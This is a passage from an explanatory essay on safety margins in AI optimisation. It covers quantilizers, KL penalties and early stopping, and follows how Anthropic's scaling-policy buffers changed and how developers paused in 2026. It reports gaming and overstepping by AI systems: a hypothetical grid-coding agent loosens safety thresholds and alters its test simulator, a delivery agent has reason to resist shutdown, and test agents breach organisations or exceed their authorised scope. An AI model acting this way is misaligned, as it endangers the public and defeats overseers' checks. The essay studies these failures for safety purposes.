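The bound covers a single choice. If the system quantilizes T choices separately, each can multiply an action's probability by 1/q, so a particular sequence can become (1/q)^T times as likely. With q = 0.01, the factor is 10,000 after two choices and 10 billion after five. A disaster that requires five particular actions in a row, which people would cause once in 10 billion attempts, could happen every time.

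If the harms of separate choices simply add up, the total stays within 1/q times the base harm. The larger factor matters when actions are harmless alone and dangerous together. Suppose an AI buys or sells one share every minute, where people would buy half the time and sell half the time. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros, and after a million minutes it runs the file as a program. Each trade the AI makes is at most twice as likely as it would be if people were trading, but the full sequence could still be a malicious program. This example is far-fetched, but a plan with many ordinary steps can be dangerous in the same way.

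Ranking whole plans instead of single steps keeps any plan from becoming more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution, but it also reduces performance. Suppose a system chooses two settings between 0 and 1, scores their sum, and starts from a base distribution in which all values are equally likely. If it picks each setting from the best eighth of values (q = 1/8), it scores 1.875 on average, and some pairs become 64 times as likely. If it picks from the best eighth of all pairs, no pair becomes more than 8 times as likely, but the average score falls to 1.67. In a language model, quantilizing each of 1,000 tokens with q = 0.5 can make an answer about 10³⁰¹ times as likely, while ranking complete answers with the same q can make it at most twice as likely.

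#### Tests against imitation

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined when quantilizing beats both copying and maximising. He treats true performance as the proxy score plus a hidden part. If the hidden part averages at least −k under the base distribution and is never positive, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its proxy score minus k/q, and no other method has a better guarantee. The error only has to be small on average over what people normally do, whereas the earlier bound on proxies required it to be small on every available policy.

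The result changes if the hidden part can be positive without limit, because a large hidden benefit could then offset a large hidden harm in the average, and the quantilizer might keep only the harm. When harm and benefit are both unlimited, only copying has any guarantee. If only the benefit is unlimited, either copying or maximising has the best guarantee, depending on the numbers.

Carey also ran three experiments in which people demonstrated a task and the agent received a flawed proxy. The quantilizers learned to imitate only the demonstrations that scored best on the proxy.

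| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy | What the maximiser did | Quantilizer compared with copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley | 901 | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | Somewhat worse |
| Make a one-legged robot hop | 3,835 | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better with q = 0.01, little different with larger q |
| Play video pinball without trapping the ball | 380 | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

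The quantilizers beat the maximiser in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation in only one. Pinball was the only task in which the theory gave them a guarantee, and they did not do best there. The theory assumes an exact quantilizer, whereas these agents were neural networks that learned from a limited number of demonstrations.

### Stopping at a target

A *satisficer* accepts any plan that reaches a threshold. Like the planner that treated all flights from 60 to 100 km as equally good, it can be safe or dangerous depending on how it breaks ties. MIRI discusses a more worrying case, in which a satisficer builds a maximiser because that is an effective way to reach the threshold. A quantilizer partly limits this risk. If people following the base distribution would hand a decision to a maximiser once in a million cases, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most once in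 10,000.

An agent with a modest goal can still take extreme actions. Suppose an agent has to deliver one parcel, and each drone it sends succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Two drones raise the chance of success to 99 per cent and three to 99.9 per cent. If the agent maximises this chance, it sends the whole fleet, because even the fiftieth drone helps a little. It also has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since a shutdown could prevent the delivery. A satisficer with a threshold of 99 per cent can stop at two drones, but sending 50 also meets its threshold.

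Capping the reward can still help if the system has other reasons to behave well. In the comments on *When to use quantilization*, one reader imagines paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. If the bonus depends only on reaching a pass mark, good teachers who care about learning can earn it without teaching to the test, though bad teachers will still teach to it. If the bonus rises with every extra point, good teachers also have a reason to teach to the test. Someone points out in reply that this depends on what the teachers care about, and that they might all exploit the test as far as they can.

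*Aspiration-based* agents treat going above the target as a miss. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm of this kind. With a single measure, it works roughly as follows:

1. Work out the range of average totals that the agent can still reach from its present situation.
2. Choose a mixture of actions whose average total equals the target.
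3. Give each situation that may come next its own target within the range reachable from there, so that these targets average out to the original one.
4. Repeat until the task ends.

If the model is right, the average total equals the target, but individual runs can still fall far from it. A drone with a target of 70 km could fly 100 km with a probability of 70 per cent and otherwise stay at home. It would crash on 35 per cent of occasions, while a drone that always flew 70 km would practically never crash. Adding a target for the average reserve would not help, because both plans leave an average of 30 km unused. Dima and colleagues propose applying further safety criteria when the agent chooses among the plans that meet its target. The safety margin then depends largely on those criteria.

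#### Whether language models stop at a target

Pihlakas and colleagues tested this in *BioBlue* (2025), a benchmark that gives language models simple control tasks with many steps. In some tasks the model has to keep a quantity near a set level, as a body does with its temperature, so too much is as bad as too little. In others it has to balance several goals, or harvest a resource without exhausting it. At each step the model sees the current numbers in plain text and chooses an action.

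The models often handled the tasks correctly at first, which suggests they understood them. Later in some runs, they began to increase one quantity without limit, ignoring its target and the other goals, and they usually did not recover. Other runs succeeded to the end. The study used GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, small models from 2024, so it is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. It shows that a short test can miss this failure, and that stating a target in the instructions may not be enough to make a model keep to it.

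### Staying close to a reference model

Developers who train language models on human feedback commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, called the *reference model*. A reader's comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* notes the similarity to quantilizing, since both methods keep a system near behaviour that people consider safe. If γ is the reference model and r(a) is the proxy score of answer a, training looks for the distribution P that maximises

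λ · E[r(a)] − KL(P‖γ)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ sets the optimisation pressure. The solution is P(a) ∝ γ(a)·e^(λ·r(a)), so answers with higher scores become more likely and a larger λ strengthens the effect.

The divergence is the average of ln(P/γ) over the answers the trained model gives. Capping it therefore limits how far the model moves on average, whereas a quantilizer limits the change for every answer. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6. If the reference model gives a disastrous answer once in a billion times, the quantilizer gives it at most once in 10 million. Another model with the same divergence could give it 25 per cent of the time, if the proxy rewarded it highly enough.

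*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that this weakness can make the penalty completely ineffective when the proxy's errors have heavy tails. For example, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ under the reference model. A trained model behaves like the reference model, except that one in every t answers gets a score that is too high by more than t. This raises the model's average score by at least one unit without making its answers any better.

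| Size of the error (t) | How often the model exploits it | Divergence, heavy-tailed errors | Divergence, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | At most 0.7 | About 5 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | At most 0.14 | About 50 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | At most 0.003 | About 5,000 |

When errors in the proxy score have heavy tails, the model can make the same gain in that score for a penalty that shrinks towards zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that it can then reach any average proxy score while being no more useful than the reference model. When the errors are normally distributed, extreme scores are so rare under the reference model that exploiting them brings an ever larger penalty. Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors, so their result is a reason for caution about future rewards and does not explain failures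 that developers had already seen.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends a different penalty, the χ² divergence, which closes this gap. It averages (P/γ − 1)² over the reference model's behaviour, so it rises steeply when a rare answer becomes much more common. For the three rows of the table, with heavy-tailed errors, it is about 10, 100 and 10,000. The method compares the situations an agent ends up in as well as its individual actions, because many small changes in action can lead to new situations. In four sets of experiments, one with language models, it prevented systems from exploiting proxies better than the usual penalty did.

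Some simpler mixtures of imitation and optimisation lack this protection. Carey points out that if an agent's score is the proxy score plus a bonus for resembling people's behaviour, and the agent always takes the highest-scoring action, it puts all its probability on that action. When the range of actions is continuous, the base distribution gives each exact action a probability of zero, so the possible hidden harm has no limit.

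### Stopping the training early

Another option is to stop optimising before true performance starts to fall. Karwowski and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule geometrically. As in the boundary optimality theorem, each policy is a point in a flat-sided region, and a reward function is an arrow pointing towards higher reward. θ is the angle between the proxy's arrow and the true reward's arrow.

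1. Training starts by moving in the direction of the proxy's arrow. If θ is below 90°, the true reward rises too.
2. When training reaches a wall of the region, it slides along the wall in whichever direction still raises the proxy. Its path now makes an angle with the proxy's arrow, and later walls make this angle larger.
3. The true reward keeps rising as long as the path is within 90° of the true arrow. Nobody knows where that arrow is, only that it lies within θ of the proxy's.
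4. The true reward is therefore certain to rise only while the angle between the path and the proxy's arrow is less than 90° − θ. Training stops when the angle reaches this value.

For the drone, let x be the distance flown and y the reserve, with a battery limit of x + y ≤ 100, and let the proxy be x. Training starts at (60, 20) and raises x until it reaches the limit at (80, 20). After that, it can raise x only by reducing the reserve, so it moves along the edge towards (100, 0), at 45° to the direction in which the proxy increases fastest.

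| True reward | θ | Stop when the path's angle reaches | Where training stops | True reward there | True reward at (100, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + 0.5y | 27° | 63° | (100, 0) | 100 | 100 |
| x + 2y | 63° | 27° | (80, 20) | 120 | 100 |

A developer can apply this rule without knowing the true reward, but needs an upper bound on θ. Training continues after it becomes harmful if the bound is too low, and stops while further progress would still be safe if the bound is too high. Maier and colleagues doubt that anyone can locate the breaking point in advance, so they conclude that developers of general-purpose systems need a principled limit on optimisation.

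Developers often monitor performance during training instead, but this can also miss the breaking point. The average true reward gave no warning when Sahoo and Shenk's model stopped answering legal questions. The share of properly formatted answers would have been a much better signal, but a developer would have had to think to check it.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

Developers would not need these methods if they could write a proxy that was safe to maximise. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates how much information such a proxy would have to contain.

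In this model, a designer's true reward r* gives every possible outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer sends the agent a message about r*, such as a set of human choices between pairs of outcomes, and the agent turns the message into a proxy reward. The agent then learns exactly how the world responds to each policy and picks the policy with the highest average proxy reward. The proxy is *consequentialist*, meaning it scores only outcomes, not the actions that led to them.

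To define a catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compare two agents that lack information about what the designer wants.

- The *contemporary value* V₀ is the best average true reward from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the world or of r*. A robot run by an untrained neural network falls over and stays there, which is useless but harmless.
- The *primordial value* V̄ is the best average true reward when an agent understands the world fully but maximises a reward unrelated to r*. A superintelligent robot of this kind might rearrange the world into something people would hate.

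A catastrophe is an average true reward below a threshold V† between these two levels. Marklund and colleagues have in mind a world where V̄ is close to zero and V₀ is well above it, so an incompetent agent is safer than a very competent one with the wrong goal.

Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards fewer outages and code that passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Its score improves while the grid loses its protection against a major blackout.

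#### The information bound

Suppose the agent's average true reward does reach V†. Under the paper's assumptions, the proxy must then contain at least

(1/p) · D bits of information about r*

Here p is the chance that a fully informed agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the worlds it might face, for the outcome where this chance is highest. D measures how far V† is above the primordial level. If b = V̄ + σ̄/2, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case, then

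D = V† · log₂(V†/b) + (1 − V†) · log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − b))

The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. In the paper's simplest case, each outcome has one of L labels, and only outcomes with one particular label turn out to be possible. The designer must send the message before learning which label that is, so the proxy has to pick out a good outcome for every label. This takes L times as much information as picking one out for a single label, and L equals 1/p.

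For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of them. They conclude that no practical amount of data would make the proxy safe. Trying a few values of b and p, with V† fixed at 0.5, shows how much this depends on the numbers.

| b | p | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 2.3 bits |
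| 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes |
| 2 to the power of −8 trillion | 1 in a billion | About 500 million terabytes |

A choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so the middle row would require at least 2.3 billion human choices, which would take a great deal of labour. Written text can convey much more per item, and the same amount of information, 290 megabytes, is far less than the text developers already use for training. Only the bottom row is clearly out of reach. It applies if good outcomes are extremely rare among all possible ones, and nobody has measured how rare they are. The bound is only a minimum, so a proxy that meets it can still be unsafe.

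#### Testing the assumptions

The main theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about any other blackout. Real reward models generalise from one case to similar ones, so Marklund and colleagues also prove a second version in which outcomes form groups. The agent can generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups, and p becomes the chance of reaching some outcome in a given group.

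They argue that p could stay just as small, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. This is plausible for narrow groups of outcomes but much less so for broad ones. For example, "the grid runs all year without a major blackout" covers very many detailed histories, and a competent operator can almost always bring about one of them. If people's preferences mostly concern broad groups like this, p is close to 1 and the bound may be only a few bits.

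In the model, the proxy is also fixed before the agent learns about the world, and the designer cannot use knowledge of the world when writing it. In practice, developers watch a system's behaviour and correct its objective. Marklund and colleagues agree that a designer can usually rule out any particular failure after finding it, but they think there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They consider continual learning of human preferences a promising remedy, but their theorems do not cover it.

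Marklund and colleagues also assume that the agent maximises its proxy exactly. But developers often stop training early and then deploy a system that no longer learns, and such a system isn't explicitly maximising anything. Marklund and colleagues leave open the question of when such systems are safe.

#### Goldilocks' Law

The paper's last theorem concerns an agent with limited optimisation pressure. The agent maximises λ times the proxy reward minus the divergence from a base distribution, as in the training of language models. The base distribution contains the policies that look best to someone with no knowledge of the world, and an agent with λ = 0 earns V₀. The theorem states that, however few bits the designer may send, there is a proxy and a λ above zero with which the agent earns more than V₀. If the designer sends fewer bits than the earlier bound requires, maximising the same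 proxy without restraint ends in catastrophe, so limited optimisation does better than either none or unrestrained optimisation. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law.

The proof uses the proxy r̂ = η·r* + noise, where η is a small positive number and the noise is independent of r*. As λ rises from zero, the agent's average true reward starts to change at the rate

η × the average variance in true reward among the base policies

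This is positive unless the base policies are always equally good, so a little optimisation helps.

The gain may be tiny. Suppose two base policies are worth 0.4 and 0.6, so the variance is 0.01, and η is 0.1. Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 then increases the average reward from 0.5 to about 0.5001. The theorem shows that the right amount of optimisation exists for some proxies, but it doesn't give a safe upper limit for λ, so a developer still has to find that amount. It also assumes that the proxy's errors are pure noise. A proxy that leaves out the reserve charge is wrong in a consistent direction, so optimising it could do harm from the first step.

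### Slack in training

Since these methods all restrain optimisation, a more relaxed training process might also produce safer systems. The philosopher Carlsmith examines this idea in *On "slack" in training*. He uses "slack" to mean how much room training leaves for a model to earn less reward than it could, rather than the distance to a written limit. He compares low slack to a financial firm that immediately fires anyone whose profits fall behind, and high slack to a firm where people drink martinis at lunch and need to make some money only occasionally.

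Training with little slack makes some kinds of model unlikely. Suppose developers train a model to help with science, and it develops a drive to satisfy its own curiosity. The drive would sometimes distract it from helping, so training with little slack would tend to remove it, while training with more slack might leave it in place. Carlsmith thinks developers could probably reduce slack by training for longer and on more data. He guesses that the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, leaves less slack than later reinforcement learning.

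However, strict training doesn't guarantee that a model learns the intended goal. If developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, and coins are the only gold objects it encounters in training, a model that pursues anything made of gold earns exactly as much reward as one that pursues coins. Stricter training can't separate the two goals unless developers add situations where they conflict, such as one where a gold cupcake is easier to reach than a gold coin.

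Carlsmith is unsure whether more slack in training is better, but he leans towards less, because strict training gives developers more confidence about what kind of model they will get. Some people hope that slack would let a model stay honest even when human raters reward misleading answers. Carlsmith considers this close to wishful thinking, because slack lets the model depart from the rewarded behaviour in any direction, and honesty is only one of them. He grants that honesty might be a likely direction if "just be honest" is a simpler policy to learn than the alternatives. A quantilizer does not rely on this hope, because its base distribution specifies the behaviour it stays close to when it gives up reward.

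## Buffers in the rules for AI development

Several AI developers have also published policies that limit their own work. These policies set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model would be dangerous under the company's existing safeguards. One example is the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Each company tests its models as they improve and commits to extra precautions when a model reaches a threshold.

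A model's capability corresponds to the distance the drone flies, and the failure boundary is the capability level at which existing safeguards would no longer prevent a disaster. More capable models bring in more money, so premise 1 holds. A company that trains right up to a threshold has no safety margin unless it has set the threshold, or the test for it, below the failure boundary.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

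Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, included a numerical buffer in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defines AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level requires stricter safeguards than the one below. Anthropic classified its models at the time as ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if, for example, it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse.

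Anthropic (2023) measured progress in *effective compute*, which is roughly the computing power needed to train an equally capable model without any improvements in technique. It committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. It designed the tests to give a warning before a model reached the level that worried it, and aimed for a sixfold gap in effective compute between the two points.

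Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so the warning is set at 100. A model tested at 99 units does not trigger the warning, and training continues until the next test, at 396 units. That test triggers the warning while the model is still well below 600. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the testing interval so that training could safely continue while staff ran the tests.

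Anthropic expected this scheme to produce models that "just barely pass the test" for the next level, after which it would pause until the safeguards were ready. The company would then rely entirely on its buffer, like the drone with a written limit of 85 km. It also planned to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. If a warning turned out to be too cautious, with a buffer of more than six, Anthropic would write a new test before continuing, so the policy set a maximum margin as well as a minimum.

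### How large a buffer needs to be

The size of a buffer depends on how fast capability grows, how long the company takes to notice and react, and how far the tests can be wrong. Let g be the factor by which effective compute grows in a year, t the time in years from one test until the company can act on the next, and e the factor by which the tests may understate capability. A model just below the warning level may really be e times further along, and it grows by a factor of gᵗ before the company can act. The buffer must therefore be at least

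B = gᵗ · e

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses hypothetical growth rates to illustrate a definition. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Progress at twice that rate would mean 81-fold growth.

| Growth per year | Time until the company can act | Buffer needed with exact tests | Buffer needed if tests understate capability by a factor of 2 |
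|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 3 months | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 9-fold | 6 months | 3 | 6 |
| 81-fold | 3 months | 3 | 6 |
| 81-fold | 6 months | 9 | 18 |

With ninefold growth a year and six months between tests, a sixfold buffer just covers a twofold error. If progress becomes twice as fast, the company has to test twice as often or triple the buffer.

Testing after every fourfold increase solves part of this problem, because faster growth brings the next test forward, from about eight months to about four in this example. But a fourfold step leaves only a factor of 1.5 of the sixfold buffer for delays and errors. Ninefold annual growth uses that up in about two months, and 81-fold growth in about one. If the tests also understate capability by a factor of two, the model that seemed to be at 99 units was really at 198, and by the next test it is at 792, above the danger level of 600.

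When these tests are wrong, they tend to underestimate how dangerous a model is. A test shows only what the evaluators got a model to do, and somebody else may get more out of it. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could establish a true upper limit on what such a model can do. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reports a similar pattern in audits for misbehaviour. In the documents Anthropic publishes with its models, newer audits found more misbehaviour in the same model than older ones had.

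Test results also vary at random, and a policy usually covers several dangers at once. Suppose a typical error (one standard deviation) is a factor of 1.5. An allowance of a factor of two is then too small about 4 per cent of the time. If a model is just below the warning level for four dangers, and the errors are independent, the chance that the allowance is too small for at least one of them is 16 per cent.

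### From a number to a judgement

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer after 13 months. The second version of its policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), kept the fourfold step in effective compute but extended the time limit from three months to six. Anthropic now had to argue that a model was "sufficiently far" below each threshold, rather than meet a fixed number. The argument had to leave "headroom" for later improvements, in case somebody stole the model or fine-tuned it in the following months.

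Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. Testing every three months had forced its teams to prioritise frequent tests over better ones, and evaluation science was not mature enough to determine precisely how large a buffer should be. Anthropic also publicly listed cases in which it had not fully met its original policy. It had finished its latest tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and that the policy needed more flexibility.

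In that domain, nobody knew how large the real margin was even when the policy specified a factor of six, so dropping the number did not necessarily bring any model closer to danger. The longer interval between tests did require a larger buffer, though, unless the tests improved. If capability grows ninefold a year and tests understate it by a factor of 2, testing every three months requires a buffer of 3.5. The same buffer would be enough for testing every six months only if the error fell from a factor of 2 to about 1.15. Anthropic did not claim an improvement of that size.

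The forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticised the new schedule as weaker than the original. Under the new schedule, Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether six months had passed since the last full assessment. The post argued that Anthropic should have committed to a full assessment at least every six months.

Another part of the new version was stricter. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. This rule is useful when tests are poor, because doubt then leads to stronger safeguards. For a model just below a threshold, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step.

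Anthropic made smaller changes in 2025. In March, it withdrew its commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before training models at the level below, because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. In May, it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, arguing that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. The May version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

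### What happened to the pledge to pause

That commitment became conditional in February 2026, in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Version | Longest gap between assessments | Written buffer | If safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Fourfold growth or 3 months | Sixfold | Pause training |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Fourfold growth or 6 months | "Sufficiently far", no number | Use equivalent temporary measures, or restrict deployment and further training |
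| 3.0 (February 2026) | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | None | Delay only under certain conditions, which depend on competitors |

Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, so if one pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The company that paused would also no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

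Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead and has not yet made a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. Anthropic can end this delay once it no longer believes that its lead is significant. The second is when there is strong evidence that all its close competitors have contained the risk, in which case Anthropic has to match them. Neither rule applies if a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards.

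This is a large change from the first version. In 2023 Anthropic compared the risk from its models with a baseline of existing risk that excluded other companies' language models, to avoid a "race to the bottom". Suppose two equally advanced companies both adopt the 2026 rules. Each has to match the other if both can show that their models are safe, but if neither can, neither has to wait, even if both would prefer to stop together. The new rules therefore work much better if outsiders can verify what each company does, and Anthropic recommends that third parties judge the safety arguments of all leading developers.

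GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, concludes that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment but did not lower any of its existing safeguards. The new version also adds some protection by requiring Anthropic to publish regular Risk Reports, some of which an outside expert must review. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on the risks other developers already create.

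Each Risk Report must explain why Anthropic believes that a model's benefits justify its risks. This puts part of the safety margin in the objective instead of in a limit. That part can protect less as the value of a release rises, as with the drone company's price on crashes. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it considered this appropriate, but it already had that freedom, which does not oblige it to pause.

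A margin can also shrink if the threshold moves. In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons covered systems that could "significantly help" capable groups make them. After a revision in May, it covered only systems that could "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts such a group would otherwise need. A model that greatly speeds up a team's work without replacing its leading specialist might meet the first description but not the second. Anthropic says the new wording better matches the danger it has in mind. If so, the real failure boundary was further away than the old wording suggested, but the revision still removed whatever early warning the old wording gave.

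These revisions resemble the long series of extensions to the maintenance intervals at Alaska Airlines and fit Rasmussen's account of organisations that adapt towards a limit. Each change had a reason and went through an approved process. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic publishes its changes and lapses, so outsiders can follow the sequence, and because some revisions made the policy stricter. The written commitments clearly became looser, but whether the real margin shrank depends on the models and safeguards, which the policy texts do not measure.

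### The margin in the EU code

A company can revise its own policy but not a rule written by someone else. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a code of practice gives them a way to show that they comply. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to a small number of companies. The code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to its text in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

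The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), does require a safety margin. Under Measure 4.1, companies that sign must define levels of risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must include a margin in that decision. It has to be appropriate to the risk and allow for uncertainty about three things:

- the source of the risk, for example because a model's capabilities may improve after the assessment
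- the assessment itself, for example because the tests may not bring out everything the model can do
- the safeguards, for example because people may get around them

The first two correspond to gᵗ and e in the buffer formula. The formula has no term for safeguards, which matter most once a model has passed a threshold and the company relies on them. If a company believes its safeguards stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests but they actually stop 95 per cent, five times as many get through as it expected.

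The margin can affect whether a company that signs the code develops, releases or uses a model, because it must base those decisions on whether the risks are acceptable. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists this rule alongside the companies' own policies. The code requires a margin but gives no figure for it, so each company that signs proposes its own. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, offers developers a template for the document they must write, and its sample text refers only to "appropriate safety margins to account for uncertainty".

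Anthropic has dropped its numerical buffer, but it still has this duty if it follows the code. Where legal requirements go further than version 3.0 of its policy, the policy leaves them to separate documents. The European requirement is therefore more durable than a company's own promise. A company could still meet it with a small margin and a persuasive justification, so its effect depends largely on how closely regulators examine that justification.

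### When the tests run out

A company can keep a buffer only if it can tell roughly how capable its models are. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", which gives a lower limit on the model's ability but no upper limit.

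Suppose a company decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can complete tasks of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. Time horizons double every four months, roughly the pace that Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The company needs six months to test again and act, and its tests may understate the horizon by a factor of two. The buffer must then be

2^(6/4) × 2 ≈ 5.7

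so the warning should come at 160/5.7, or about 28 hours. The test cannot distinguish a model at 20 hours, which could safely continue, from one at 100 hours, which could not. Both results are "at least 16 hours".

The company could treat every model above 16 hours as having reached the warning level. This keeps the margin and brings the safeguards forward by about three months, the time a model would take to get from 16 to 28 hours. Or it could build longer tests, but this takes time and money, and the models continue to improve in the meantime. If it does neither, it has to rely on opinion. A saturated test still works for a lower threshold. For example, if the danger began at 40 hours, the warning should come at about 7 hours, well within METR's range.

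Anthropic has already had this kind of difficulty. In 2024 it planned to rule out dangerous abilities in AI research by checking whether a model could do something easier, a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. By February 2026 it judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy required such an analysis only for models past the threshold. This was a precaution, but a report does not itself reduce a model's abilities or strengthen its safeguards.

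### Pauses and withheld releases in 2026

Developers also held back in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the top level in its safety policy. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026).

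OpenAI then paused one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks. This training was aimed at preparing its latest models for release, and OpenAI kept the largest planned run of this type on hold until 28 August. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) formally placed Astra at the Critical level, and two days later OpenAI began to release the model to selected customers. It limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

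This decision is evidence for both sides. OpenAI treated Astra as possibly dangerous before it was sure, as a company with a buffer should. But it still released the model, so the margin now depends on how well the restrictions work. Astra was released only seven months after GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's first model launched under the precautions for "High" cyber risk, which is one level lower. A company that tested every six months might have had only one scheduled test between the two.

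Anthropic also reacted to incidents. In July, it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during wrongly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It did this six months after attaching conditions to its formal pledge to pause, so a company may pause even without a binding promise.

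OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. It stopped all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, and said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. The pause followed a failure, though reports differ on which one. A Press Trust of India report linked the decision to an incident in a training run on 20 September, while the Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026), linked it to events in the summer.

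The strongest example of a margin kept in advance is OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). It acted on a test result, much as the drone company might shorten its flights after a close call rather than waiting for a crash. However, the decision followed a summer of incidents, so it does not show that OpenAI would have been equally cautious without them.

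How much margin a pause restores depends on what the company does with the time. If effective compute grows ninefold per year, a two-week pause leaves it only about 8 per cent lower than uninterrupted training would, which is tiny compared with a sixfold buffer. If the company uses those two weeks to fix a serious weakness in its safeguards, the gain can be much larger. OpenAI and Anthropic both described their pauses as time to strengthen controls, but outsiders would need to test the safeguards before and after a pause to know how much safety it added.
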